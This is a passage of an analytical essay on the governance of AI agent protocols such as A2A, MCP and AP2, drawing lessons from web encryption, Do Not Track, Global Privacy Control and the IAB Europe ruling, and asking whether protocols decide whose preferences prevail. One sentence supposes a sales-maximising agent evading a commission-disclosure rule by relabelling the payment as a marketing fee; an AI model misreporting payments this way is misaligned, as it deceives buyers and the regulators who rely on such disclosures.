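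The large cloud companies make forking harder still. Google, Microsoft and AWS have built A2A into their platforms, and all three have seats on its committee. A fork would need their help or have to do without their customers. Bucknall and colleagues similarly point out that many of the companies that might back an alternative to MCP already support MCP through the AAIF.

The threat of leaving can still give a large company influence. IBM had its own working protocol, and after merging it into A2A, it had a seat on the committee. iTnews' *Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft to make AI agents interoperable* reports that those three companies have formed their own consortium, so the biggest firms clearly don't feel limited to existing bodies. A guesthouse owner who threatened to start a rival protocol would have much less influence.

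### What public bodies are doing

Governments have begun to work on agent standards but don't control the protocols in use. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its stated aims include trusted adoption of agents and "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". People who use agents in other countries have little reason to share the second aim.

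The initiative has concentrated on security and identity. It has supported a concept paper on how agents prove who they are and what they may do, and a request for public comments on securing agents. NIST staff have since written a series of posts on these subjects, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. Better identity checks would not settle how sellers are ranked or who pays for a mistake.

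The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have both started developing standards for AI agents. The ITU gives governments a formal role that they lack at the IETF and the AAIF. People therefore get some representation through their governments, though a government may care more about its telecoms companies or about surveillance than about shoppers.

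Formal bodies also tend to be slow. Bucknall and colleagues warn policymakers that standards from traditional processes may lose to faster ones from industry. They see NIST's engagement with industry protocols as a sign that governments recognise this. Some public institutions have joined the AAIF instead. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) attributes the AAIF's growth in the spring partly to government agencies, national laboratories and universities. Those that joined as associates, the free tier for such bodies, have no vote.

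A government without a seat on A2A's committee can still pass a law requiring shopping agents to disclose commissions and leave the engineers to work out how. The companies on the committee would then have a good reason to add a field for commissions, because their customers would need it to comply. But legislators would first have to learn that the field is missing, and very few of them read protocol specifications.

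## What earlier internet standards show about correcting a default

Adding a commission field to A2A would change a standard that companies have already built on. Engineers, regulators and campaigners have tried to make similar changes to web encryption, online tracking and advertising consent. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has also tried to prevent bad defaults by writing down values for designers to consider. Some of these efforts worked far better than others, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether the change required effort from companies or reduced their revenue, and on whether anyone could penalise them for ignoring it.

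### Encrypting the web

In 2017, half of the most popular websites were still unencrypted by default, 17 years after a standard method became available. This saved owners money and benefited anyone positioned between a visitor and a site, such as a government monitoring traffic or an internet provider inserting its own adverts into pages. Visitors couldn't fix it, because only a site's owner could install the certificate a browser needs for a secure connection.

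Payment pages were an early exception. Bucknall and colleagues explain that card industry rules required encryption there. A shop that refused could lose the ability to take cards.

For other sites, the pressure grew in 2013, when leaked documents revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen and Moura, 2016) describes the "encryption rush" that followed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and the University of Michigan set up Let's Encrypt, which provides free certificates and software to install them automatically. Aertsen and Moura found that in its first year Let's Encrypt was reaching the cheaper end of the hosting market, where the price of a certificate mattered most. The US government required all federal websites to support encryption by the end of 2016. Browsers started to warn people about unencrypted sites,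 and from July 2018 Chrome labelled every such page "Not secure".

Free certificates and browser warnings gave website owners different reasons to encrypt. Suppose encryption is worth $500 a year to a shop's visitors but only $20 to its owner, who would have to spend $150 on a certificate and installation. The owner leaves the site unencrypted. If free, automated certificates cut the cost to $10, encrypting becomes worthwhile. A browser warning that would drive away $200 of business makes it worthwhile even at $150.

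Bucknall and colleagues credit the free certificates, the warnings and the federal mandate together. These overlapped in time, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but the 2017 figure suggests that free certificates and the federal deadline had not been enough by themselves. By contrast, DNSSEC, a system for verifying the internet's address directory, dates from 2005 and still has single-digit adoption. Browsers don't warn people when a site lacks it, so an owner who ignores it loses no visitors.

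### Do Not Track

Advertising companies could follow people from site to site and build profiles of their interests unless those people took steps to prevent it. Do Not Track, which privacy researchers proposed in 2009, was a one-line signal that a browser could send to ask sites not to do this.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many web standards, set up a working group in 2011 to define the signal. Its members agreed that a browser should send it only if the user had chosen to. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send it by default. Roy Fielding, an editor of the draft standard, wrote a change to the widely used Apache web server that made it ignore the signal from that browser. Apache's developers later removed it. The main US advertising alliance told its members that they didn't have to honour a signal that a browser maker had switched on.

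The advertisers were right that if Microsoft sends the signal for everyone, it doesn't show what a particular person wants. But they treated a missing signal as permission, even though that doesn't show much either, since most people never change the setting.

Suppose 700 out of 1,000 people object to tracking, and one person in ten changes a setting they dislike. If the signal is off by default, 70 people turn it on, and 630 objectors go unprotected. If it is on by default, 30 people turn it off, and the other 970 send it, including 270 who don't mind tracking. Without changing anyone's opinion, the default determines whether advertisers have 930 people to track or 30, which is why it caused such a fight.

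Microsoft stopped turning Do Not Track on by default in 2015, and W3C closed the working group in January 2019 without finishing the standard. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, every major browser had adopted Do Not Track, but it never had legal force. Most sites ignored it.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) sends a very similar signal. According to *Technical Report* (2025), Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown Law and Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University proposed it, working with browser makers, campaign groups and newspapers.

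The big difference is that some US states legally require sites to honour GPC. Californians have a right to opt out of the sale and sharing of their personal information, and the state's rules recognise GPC as a way to exercise it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. *Technical Report* lists four states with such a requirement as of November 2025, while Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating Global Privacy Control's Not-So-Simple Implementation* counts ten that would require sites to honour GPC or a similar signal by the end of that year.

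Colorado's rules compromise on the old argument about defaults. A browser that comes pre-installed on a device can't have the signal on by default, but picking a browser marketed for privacy can count as a choice to send it. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) reports that California will require every browser to include GPC from 2027. The law doesn't require browsers to turn it on.

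Legal backing has helped, but compliance is still patchy. For *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 popular websites from California in late 2025. Some sites use an advertising industry interface that tells other companies whether a visitor has opted out. When the researchers sent GPC, 46.6% of sites with the older version of this interface and 47.2% of sites with the newer version recorded an opt-out. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that only 15% of sites with the newer version did so in April 2024. That is a large improvement, though the samples differed.

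The preference often did not reach advertisers. Even in the first crawl, before the researchers opted out of anything, 82.7% of advertisers never received a message in either format. In the older format, the character that records an opt-out also defaults to "N" for no.

Aziz and Wilson also counted tracking pixels, invisible images that send a record of the visit to another company. Depending on the opt-out method, 5% to 7% of sites stopped loading the pixels, and another 57% to 64% loaded fewer. The rest loaded as many as before or more. Some of the remaining tracking could be legal, since a site may still share data with contractors that agree not to use it for their own business. Those contracts are private, so outsiders can't check them.

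### IAB Europe and responsibility for a standard

In Europe, the advertising industry wrote its own standard for consent. IAB Europe, a trade association, launched the Transparency and Consent Framework in 2018 to help its members comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. When someone answers a consent banner, software encodes the answer in a string of characters. Data brokers and advertising platforms receive this string when they take part in automated auctions for the right to show that person an advert.

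Under the framework, some companies could build an advertising profile without the person's consent by claiming a "legitimate interest" in doing so, unless the person objected. Aziz and Wilson cite two studies that found advertisers abusing this provision to ignore opt-outs on over 70% of the sites sampled.

In February 2022 the Belgian Data Protection Authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to submit a plan for fixing the framework. IAB Europe appealed, arguing that it had no access to the data its members processed and so wasn't responsible for it. The Belgian court asked the EU's highest court for guidance.

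The answer came in March 2024, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024). The judges held that the string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. They also held that an association that writes such rules can be a "joint controller", meaning that it shares legal responsibility for the processing. This depends on three things:

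- The framework contains binding technical rules and detailed rules for storing and passing on the consent data.
- The association influences the processing for its own purposes.
- It thereby decides, together with its members, why and how the processing happens.

IAB Europe's responsibility doesn't depend on whether it can see the data. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes that the association's power to exclude members who broke its rules reinforced its influence. But its responsibility doesn't automatically extend to what other companies later do with the preferences, such as targeting adverts.

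The Belgian court applied this ruling on 14 May 2025. According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), the court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the violations and the fine. It held IAB Europe jointly responsible for processing people's preferences within the framework, but not for processing entirely within the auction protocol. IAB Europe (2025) said this confirmed its limited role. IAB Europe (2026) reported in January that the court had also annulled the regulator's approval of the corrective plan, partly because the plan covered processing for which the association wasn't responsible.

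By then IAB Europe had changed the default. Its *Understanding the Transparency & Consent Framework v2.2* (2023) describes new rules, which companies had to follow by November 2023. The rules stopped companies from claiming a legitimate interest in personalising adverts or content, required an easy way to withdraw consent, and set a suspension of at least four weeks for falsifying the string. The association linked some changes to its corrective plan and others to new case law and regulators' guidance. So the regulator's decision, which a court later annulled, contributed to a correction within two years.

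The same reasoning probably wouldn't make A2A's steering committee responsible for how agents use personal data. A2A has few detailed rules about storing such data, companies can use it without joining anything, and the committee can't expel them. The organisations behind AP2 are closer to IAB Europe's position, because an AP2 mandate records a person's consent and the protocol specifies who receives that record. To hold them responsible, a court would still have to find that they influence the processing for their own purposes. A drawback of the ruling is that a standards body can reduce its legal risk by writing fewer rules about personal data, which could leave users with less protection.

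### Writing values down in advance

The IETF has tried to get designers to think about such problems before they finish a protocol. In July 2013 its Internet Architecture Board published RFC 6973, a guide to privacy in protocol design. (RFCs are the IETF's numbered documents, and many are only advice.) According to the guide, designers of a protocol with several modes should check whether the default exposes the least personal data, and explain their choice if it doesn't.

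*RFC 8280 Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (ten Oever and Cath, 2017) later extended the approach to human rights such as free expression. *RFC 8890* (Nottingham, 2020) explains why the board believes IETF decisions should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. APNIC's *RFC 8890* (2020) specifies that end users are "actual people".

There isn't much evidence that these documents changed protocols. *Recent Trends on Privacy-Preserving Technologies under Standardization at the IETF* (2023) describes several IETF projects that hide people's web lookups or addresses, and it cites RFC 6973 when explaining one of the risks. But the first reports of the mass surveillance appeared a month before RFC 6973, so engineers already had a strong reason to work on privacy.

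Grover and ten Oever write in *RFC 9620*, the 2024 update to the human rights guide, that privacy reviews and human rights assessments of protocols are "neither standardized nor implemented". They also warn that reviews near the end of the process are less likely to lead to significant changes. Security receives more formal attention because every RFC must include a section on it. At first, though, many authors met that requirement by simply writing that their memo didn't discuss security issues.

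Even a rule in the standard itself can fail. In its first cookie standard, published in 1997, the IETF told browser makers to block most third-party cookies by default. Such cookies are small files that let an advertising company recognise someone across many sites. Netscape and Microsoft, which made the leading browsers, ignored the rule. *HTTP Cookies* explains that the IETF never edits a published RFC, so a correction requires a new document. The 2011 standard left the decision to browser makers. Safari and Firefox eventually blocked third-party cookies by default, partly to attract people who cared about privacy.

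### Effort, revenue and penalties

| Attempted change | Cost to the companies that had to act | Penalty for ignoring it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypting websites | Money and effort, until free certificates | Browser warnings that deter visitors | Became the norm |
| Do Not Track | Advertising revenue | None | Most sites ignored it |
| GPC | Advertising revenue | Legal action in some US states | Nearly half of the sites tested recorded it |
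| Ending "legitimate interest" for personalised adverts | Advertising revenue | A fine and an order to fix the framework | IAB Europe changed its rules |
| IETF guides to privacy and rights | Designers' time | None | Little direct evidence of change |

When effort is the obstacle, making a change easier can help a lot. AP2 could probably fix one of its gaps this way, by supplying software that automatically sends buyers a copy of each mandate. Better tools wouldn't get a seller to reveal a profitable commission. That would take a penalty, which could come from the law or from a company that sellers depend on, as shops depended on card networks.

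Enforcement is easier when outsiders can check compliance. Anyone can see whether a website is encrypted. With Global Privacy Control (GPC), a regulator can send the signal and see how a site responds, but it is harder to find out what happens to the data later. A commission field would be harder still to check, because outsiders would need the company's accounts.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the methods that worked for encryption could also work for MCP. Developers could get free tools to scan and certify tool servers, official software could warn users about uncertified ones, and large companies or government agencies could refuse to rely on them. They caution that none of this helps until the specification defines the relevant security feature.

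### Where the comparison with agents is weak

The early internet grew out of publicly funded research, whereas companies have paid for nearly all of the agent protocols in use. Bucknall and colleagues point out that these companies may see a protocol as a commercial asset. Web encryption is therefore a less reliable guide to what will happen with A2A, although companies such as Google were also important to the success of web encryption. The advertising framework is a closer match because it was a private standard whose users profited from the default.

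Agent protocols have also spread much faster. By February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's launch, there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers. Old methods are already hard to remove. In November 2025 MCP replaced its original system for registering clients with servers, but kept it as a fallback so that existing servers would still work. One study found flaws in how 96.6% of the tested servers with logins had implemented the original system.

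A2A may still be easier to correct. Kochar and colleagues found that 16 of 22 large technology and AI companies used MCP in their own products, but only five used A2A. A2A's committee also showed with version 1.0 that it was willing to make breaking changes.

A privacy signal is harder to deliver through agents than through a browser. A browser can attach Global Privacy Control (GPC) to every request, but a travel agent may pass a user's name and dates to a hotel agent the user has never heard of. MCP and A2A have no fields for privacy preferences, so Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes that carry GPC in the general-purpose "meta" field. In one, an assistant plans a trip to Japan and attaches the signal to every message and tool call. The signal doesn't change the itinerary, but it stops the system from saving the trip to the user's profile. In another, an agent researches a phone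 on eight publishers' sites. The publishers that honour the signal stop logging the agent's visits, but the AI provider's log stays much the same.

The biggest difference may be that agents can adapt to a new rule with little human effort. Millions of site owners had to install certificates or find a host that would do it for them. An agent could read a new version of A2A and rewrite its own connection code in minutes. Bucknall and colleagues add that developers update the models behind agents every few months, so some security problems might go away without any change to the protocol.

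This would make a change easier but wouldn't give sellers a reason to want it. An agent trained to maximise sales could adapt to a rule on commissions by relabelling the payment as a marketing fee. A buyer's agent could refuse to deal with sellers who leave the field blank, much as browsers warned people away from unencrypted sites. A few companies that make popular assistants could make this refusal the default and probably change sellers' behaviour quickly, but some of those companies may be earning commissions too.

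## Whether the protocol becomes the method of combining preferences

Companies fought over defaults such as Do Not Track because a default could settle whose wishes prevailed. A broader claim is that agent protocols have become the procedure for turning many people's conflicting wishes into one outcome. If so, whoever writes a protocol also decides how much each person's wishes count.

### Game forms

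Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people with conflicting interests, offers a precise way to state the claim. Its basic object is the game form, which consists of the moves each player may make and a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of moves. In an election, the moves are ballots and the rule is the method of counting them.

A game form contains no preferences. *Legitimacy of collective decisions* (2023) explains that a game form becomes a game once each player has preferences over the outcomes. Predicting the result also requires an assumption about how the players behave, for instance that each makes the best move available given what the others do. *Reasoning about Social Choice Functions* (2011) calls such an assumption a "solution concept".

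Suppose each agent i has preferences Rᵢ and a strategy sᵢ that turns those preferences into a move. If g is the outcome rule and there are n agents, then

outcome = g(s₁(R₁), s₂(R₂), …, sₙ(Rₙ))

Any procedure that assigns an outcome to every set of preferences is an aggregation mechanism. A protocol that fixes both the agents' possible moves and the resulting outcomes does this for any given strategies, so it is an aggregation mechanism whether or not its designers intended it to be.

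The formula includes strategies as well as the rule, so the same protocol can give different results with different models. In Anthropic's office market, for example, Opus sellers got more than Haiku sellers for the same goods. Many protocols also specify only the moves agents can make. If two travellers' agents ask an airline for the last seat on a flight, A2A specifies how they ask but not who gets the seat. The airline's software supplies that part of the rule, and it could choose the earliest request, the highest bid or a request at random.

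### How the order of votes can decide everything

Suppose three colleagues send their agents to choose a city for a team meeting.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | Athens | Bergen | Cork |
| Agent 2 | Bergen | Cork | Athens |
| Agent 3 | Cork | Athens | Bergen |

The agents vote between two cities, then between the winner and the remaining city. Athens beats Bergen by two votes to one, Bergen beats Cork, and Cork beats Athens. Because no city beats both of the others, the result depends on which pair they vote on first.

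| First vote | If agents vote honestly | If agents look ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Athens or Bergen | Athens wins, then loses to **Cork** | **Bergen** wins, then beats Cork |
| Bergen or Cork | Bergen wins, then loses to **Athens** | **Cork** wins, then beats Athens |
| Athens or Cork | Cork wins, then loses to **Bergen** | **Athens** wins, then beats Bergen |

The colleagues' preferences are the same in every row, but with honest voting, the city that joins last always wins. A developer might have the agents consider cities alphabetically, or in the order people suggested them, without realising that the order determines where the team meets.

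The last column assumes that the agents know each other's rankings. In the first row, Agent 1 sees that Athens would later lose to Cork, which Agent 1 likes least, so Agent 1 votes for Bergen. Looking ahead changes which agents benefit from each order, but the outcome still depends on the order.

The order of the votes can change the result only when the group's preferences form a cycle. With three voters, three options and every ranking equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings form a cycle, or about 5.6%. Cycles also seem to be rare in real elections. If one city would beat each of the others head-to-head, voters who vote honestly will choose it in any order.

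Cycles are much more likely when options have several terms that can vary, as deals between agents usually do. Suppose three agents divide $90 by majority vote. An equal split loses to 45, 45 and 0, which loses to 0, 60 and 30, which loses to 40, 0 and 50, which loses to 45, 45 and 0 again. Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved in the 1970s that majority rule is generally unstable in this way when options vary along several dimensions. Whoever controls the order of the votes can then lead the group to almost any result, if the members vote honestly at each step.

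A better voting rule would help, but only partly. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that when there are at least three possible outcomes and players may have any preferences, any rule that doesn't use chance either lets a single player dictate the outcome or sometimes makes somebody's best move depend on what the others do. Under any rule of the second kind, an agent that predicts the others well has an advantage, so a protocol can't generally make up for the difference between a strong model and a weak one.

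### Five protocols without a vote

No major agent protocol contains a voting rule. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared five specifications as of June 2026. They were MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Network Protocol (which routes messages between agents), and ERC-8004 (a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain).

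They checked each protocol for six functions that they think a group of agents needs to govern itself. A protocol scored 2 for each function it fully specified, 1 for each it partly specified and 0 for each it didn't specify, so the maximum was 12.

| Function | MCP | A2A | Agent Communication Protocol | Agent Network Protocol | ERC-8004 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership: admitting and removing participants | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
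| Deliberation: structured argument and reply | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dissent: keeping minority views in the record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human escalation: sending decisions to a person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit: a tamper-evident log of the decision | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No protocol scored 2 on anything, and voting, dissent and human escalation were absent from all five.

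Kang and Diponegoro give the example of five agents that must decide whether a software design meets a company's compliance rules. The agents' votes stay sealed until everyone has voted, the minority's reasons go into the record, and a human executive takes over if average confidence falls below 0.6. A2A can carry all the messages this requires, but only as ordinary content, so it would not stop the agent that counts the votes from ignoring one.

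The scores depend on criteria that Kang and Diponegoro chose themselves, drawing on Jürgen Habermas's political theory, parliamentary procedure and corporate standards. They acknowledge that other traditions might suggest different criteria. A2A's designers set out to let one agent give work to another, so a low score for running a committee isn't evidence of bad design. One of the two highest scores went to IBM's protocol, which had merged into A2A ten months earlier.

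The zeros for human escalation are debatable too. An A2A task can pause in the "input required" state while the client's agent asks its user what to do, and MCP lets a tool server request information from a person. Kang and Diponegoro don't count MCP's feature because it has no conditions for sending a group's decision to someone with authority over it. But they define a score of 1 as partial coverage of a function, and a pause for human input arguably qualifies. Scoring both protocols 1 here would raise their totals to 2 out of 12 but wouldn't change the finding about voting and dissent.

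### What decides when nobody votes

Even if a protocol has no voting rule, a group's conflicting wishes have to produce some outcome. Suppose a builder must drill for one day in a block of flats, and five residents' agents contact the builder's agent about which of three days it should be. Each resident prefers one day and has no preference between the other two.

| Resident | Preferred day | Would pay to get it | Agent replies after |
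| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Monday | $10 | 4 seconds |
| 2 | Monday | $10 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | Monday | $5 | 6 seconds |
| 4 | Tuesday | $60 | 3 seconds |
| 5 | Wednesday | $20 | 1 second |

Monday would win a vote. If the builder's agent accepts the first reply, as the buyers' agents in Magentic Marketplace usually did, the drilling happens on Wednesday. If it accepts the highest payment, the drilling happens on Tuesday.

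A2A connects one client with one remote agent at a time, so the builder's agent has five separate conversations. Resident 4 can offer it $60 in one of them without the other residents finding out. A2A's rule against revealing tasks to unauthorised callers makes sense for a booking, but here it hides a side deal about a decision that affects everyone in the building.

Without a vote, the result tends to depend on private deals, speed and ability to pay. The developer of the builder's agent could prevent this by programming it to collect five replies and count them, and A2A would carry the votes. But a builder has little reason to turn down $60, and somebody has to think of holding a vote.

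For most of what agents do now, a vote would be pointless. When someone buys shoes, the buyer and the seller can each refuse, and hardly anyone else is affected. A majority vote also isn't always the fairest method, because it counts people but not how strongly they feel. Resident 4 may have a newborn who sleeps badly, while the three who prefer Monday barely care.

### The case for bargaining instead

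Some economists and technologists think personal agents will make much collective decision-making unnecessary. They build on Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people would settle conflicts through deals that left them all better off. In reality, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result usually costs too much, so governments impose general rules.

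In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could remove most of those costs. (He works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) In one of his examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that a delivery truck could use. Her family's agent broadcasts a high price for driving past, and the truck's agent works out whether to pay the residents or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach a hospital, the residents' agents drop the price, whereas a general ban could not distinguish her trip from the truck's. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Obadia (2026) presents a similar vision, in which agents are people's "faithful representatives".

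Bargaining works well in the block of flats. Suppose the residents have voted for Monday, and Resident 4 then pays the three who wanted Monday $12, $12 and $6 to accept Tuesday. Each receives more than Monday was worth to them, and Resident 4 gets a $60 benefit for $30. The deal leaves these four better off than the vote did and Resident 5 no worse off, and the agents could arrange it in seconds.

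However, the deal depended on the residents having a right to choose the day. If the builder has that right, Resident 4 can pay the builder just over $25, the most that the three supporters of Monday could offer together. The drilling still happens on Tuesday, but those three get nothing. Who starts with the right therefore determines who pays whom, even when it doesn't affect the day.

Who holds the right sometimes changes the outcome as well, even when bargaining is free. Suppose the truck's operator saves $70 by using the street. The family can afford at most $40 to keep the truck away but would want at least $100 to put up with the fumes. If the truck has a right to pass, the family can't pay enough to stop it, and it drives through. If the family has a right to clean air, the operator won't pay $100 to save $70, so the truck goes round.

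Krier calls the initial allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", and he would start from existing law and change it through democratic politics. That works well for noise and fumes, which courts have dealt with for centuries. It helps less with questions that the law often leaves to the parties, such as how long a seller's agent must keep an offer open. Unless the parties agree on something else, the default in somebody's software determines the answer.

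A deal can also harm people who take no part in it, such as the guests of two hotels whose agents agree to keep prices high. Krier responds that agents could quickly form coalitions, so that 10,000 residents could bargain with a factory as a group, and that governments could pay for agents for those who can't afford one. But somebody still has to decide who counts as affected and find them all. A2A has no procedure for this, and Krier lists protocols for "multi-party discovery" among the infrastructure his plan requires.

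Another difficulty is getting people to state their preferences honestly. In Krier's scheme for a property development, homeowners privately state the lowest payment they would accept, software combines these into one offer to the developer, and the owners all receive the same price. Krier says that nobody gains by exaggerating, but an owner sometimes can. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, all of them must agree, and the developer would pay up to $150,000 in total. The common price has to be at least $30,000, or the third owner would refuse. If that owner claims to need $45,000, the total rises from $90,000 to $135,000 and the developer still accepts. Owners would have no reason to exaggerate if the price didn't depend on what they said, but then some worthwhile deals would fail. Krier also suggests a fee for people who keep naming excessive prices, and somebody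 would have to set that too.

His proposal keeps voting for matters such as a neighbourhood's character, on which each person would have an equal vote regardless of wealth. Somebody must therefore decide which questions go to a vote and which go to the highest bidder. The essay makes a strong case for replacing many general rules with individual deals, but it doesn't show that a society of bargaining agents could do without collective choices, because the proposal relies on them to set the starting rights, determine who is affected and choose between money and votes.

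### A test with three conditions

Bargaining and voting can both run on the same protocol, so the existence of a protocol doesn't prove that it combines anyone's preferences. The claim holds for a particular protocol only if three conditions are met:

1. Changing the protocol changes outcomes, even when nobody's preferences change.
2. Agents can't avoid the protocol at a reasonable cost.
3. The body that governs the protocol controls the rule that makes the difference.

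The requirement that outcomes change excludes rules like the date format. The requirement about avoidance is a matter of degree. If buying elsewhere would take a shopper $5 worth of effort, she will put up with a rule that costs her $2, but she will buy elsewhere if she notices one that costs her $8. The effort needed to avoid a rule therefore limits how much harm it can do to people who notice it.

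The requirement of control separates a protocol from the software around it. If A2A's committee rewrote the message format and the airline still gave the last seat to the highest bidder, the airline, not the protocol, would be deciding between the travellers.

| | Do outcomes change with its rules? | Is it hard to avoid? | Do its governors control the decisive rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2A | Slightly | No | Mostly no |
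| AP2 | Yes, for some mistaken purchases | Partly | They share control with card networks and the law |
| A large marketplace | Yes | Yes for many sellers, less so for shoppers | Yes |

### A2A: thin, extensible and still little used

A2A standardises only the Agent Card, the task, the message and the artifact, according to *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* (Ghumare, 2026). The rest of the specification covers how to transport them. Rijo counts eleven operations in version 1.0, and the core operations don't rank offers, count votes or divide money. Other software makes most of the decisions, but A2A's rules can still influence some outcomes. The default of waiting for each reply can affect which seller an agent hears from first, and the remote agent's control of the task history can affect who wins an argument.

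Avoiding A2A is also easy at present. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, recommends A2A to other developers but says that it "continues to have low usage" and that advanced work with several agents still takes place on a single machine. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that support had grown from about 50 organisations to more than 150 in a year, with production use in areas such as supply chains and insurance. However, an organisation can support a standard without relying on it.

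A public catalogue, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, lists 421 providers with an Agent Card and counts only 258 of the cards as following the specification. The second figure is probably too low, because the catalogue treats some cards' use of a field called supportedInterfaces as an error, and Ghumare explains that this is the correct name in version 1.0. Even 421 is a small number for a protocol meant to connect agents across the economy, although the catalogue can't include agents that companies use only internally.

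Some of that internal use involves little conflict. For example, Eon's assistant and its specialist agents don't represent a buyer and a seller.

*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) also lists several rivals to A2A, including a proposal to take agent traffic off HTTP, the web protocol that the others use. An analyst Branscombe interviewed calls the situation a "land grab". As long as no protocol dominates, a company that dislikes A2A's rules can use another protocol or an ordinary website.

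A2A's committee doesn't control everything that runs over the protocol either, because of extensions. According to A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A*, anyone can define one, and it can add new data, operations or stages to a task. A voting extension could work like this:

1. The agent that runs the vote declares the extension in its Agent Card.
2. A voter's agent asks to use it by naming it in a request.
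3. The agent running the vote confirms that the extension is active.
4. The voter's agent casts its ballot with an operation that the extension defines.

Extensions are off by default, and an agent can ignore a request for one it doesn't support. A resident's agent could therefore ask for a vote on the drilling day, and the builder's agent could ignore the request. Extensions also can't add fields to A2A's core objects or values to its fixed lists. For instance, an extension would have to attach "disputed" as a label to an existing task state rather than add it as a tenth state.

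A2A Protocol lists four example extensions, including one that adds timestamps and another that traces an agent's steps. None of the four concerns voting. Kang and Diponegoro found no governance extension at all, though they could easily have missed one on a company's own website.

Extensions can still influence whose wishes prevail. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Twilio, a communications company, that publishes an agent's response time so that others can consider it when choosing between agents. This is useful for phone calls, where a pause is awkward, but in a marketplace it could add to the advantage fast sellers already have.

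An agent can also mark an extension as required and reject clients that don't follow it. Companies can buy software to enforce this. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* documents a gateway that rejects any request lacking the extensions its operator has chosen. A large airline could use such a gateway to make every buyer's agent accept its rules on refunds or identity, without a vote by A2A's committee. If agents had no practical alternative to that airline, its extension would come much closer to passing the test than A2A does.

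A2A could also come closer to being a method of combining preferences. The Linux Foundation says its roadmap includes bringing together the various efforts to build registries. If the committee adopted a standard registry with a standard way of ranking agents, it would control a rule that determines which sellers buyers hear from.

### Payment protocols: deciding what a buyer can express

AP2 can change outcomes more directly. In the tennis shoe example, replacing the written description with a list of product IDs made the agent's mistake harder for an adjudicator to see. That may change whether the buyer or the merchant bears the loss, even though what each of them wants has not changed.

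AP2 also limits who can take part. An agent that uses it over A2A must declare at least one of four roles: merchant, shopper, credentials provider and payment processor. These suit an ordinary sale, but AP2 has no role for a mediator or for a neighbour affected by the purchase. Five residents could choose one agent to buy something for all of them, but AP2 wouldn't record how they settled their differences.

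More than 60 organisations supported AP2 by April 2026, but a merchant can still avoid it by using the Agentic Commerce Protocol or an ordinary card payment. The shopper has less choice because the company behind her assistant decides which payment protocols it supports. She probably won't know which one it used.

AP2's developers decide what a standard mandate can contain, but card networks and courts decide who pays when something goes wrong. A network could require merchants to refund any purchase that didn't match the buyer's original request, whatever AP2 recorded. AP2 is therefore only part of how disputes are settled, but it is an important part because adjudicators can't easily enforce a preference that wasn't recorded.

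### Marketplaces: the strongest case

A large marketplace comes closest to meeting all three conditions. It can set the order of search results, decide when buyers see offers, and choose which agents may enter. Amazon alone could decide to block Meta's Muse. When it did, shoppers who had sent the agent to the store had to do the shopping themselves or go elsewhere, although their preferences hadn't changed.

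The weakest point is whether people can avoid the marketplace. A shopper can open another website, often with little effort. An independent seller who makes most of her sales on Amazon can't leave as easily, and neither can a buyer who wants something that only Amazon's sellers stock. Competition restrains a marketplace on matters that shoppers notice, such as prices and delivery, but it does much less to help a seller whose better offer they never saw.

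Personal agents could weaken marketplaces by comparing many shops at once. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, argues that the effects will depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several. An agent that works across platforms lets its user avoid any one marketplace's rules, while an assistant that belongs to the marketplace does not.

Even an agent that searches every service it can find relies on someone to tell it which services exist. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services also influences which ones they find. If most assistants used one registry, its operator could gain much of the power that marketplaces have now, even if every protocol involved were open.

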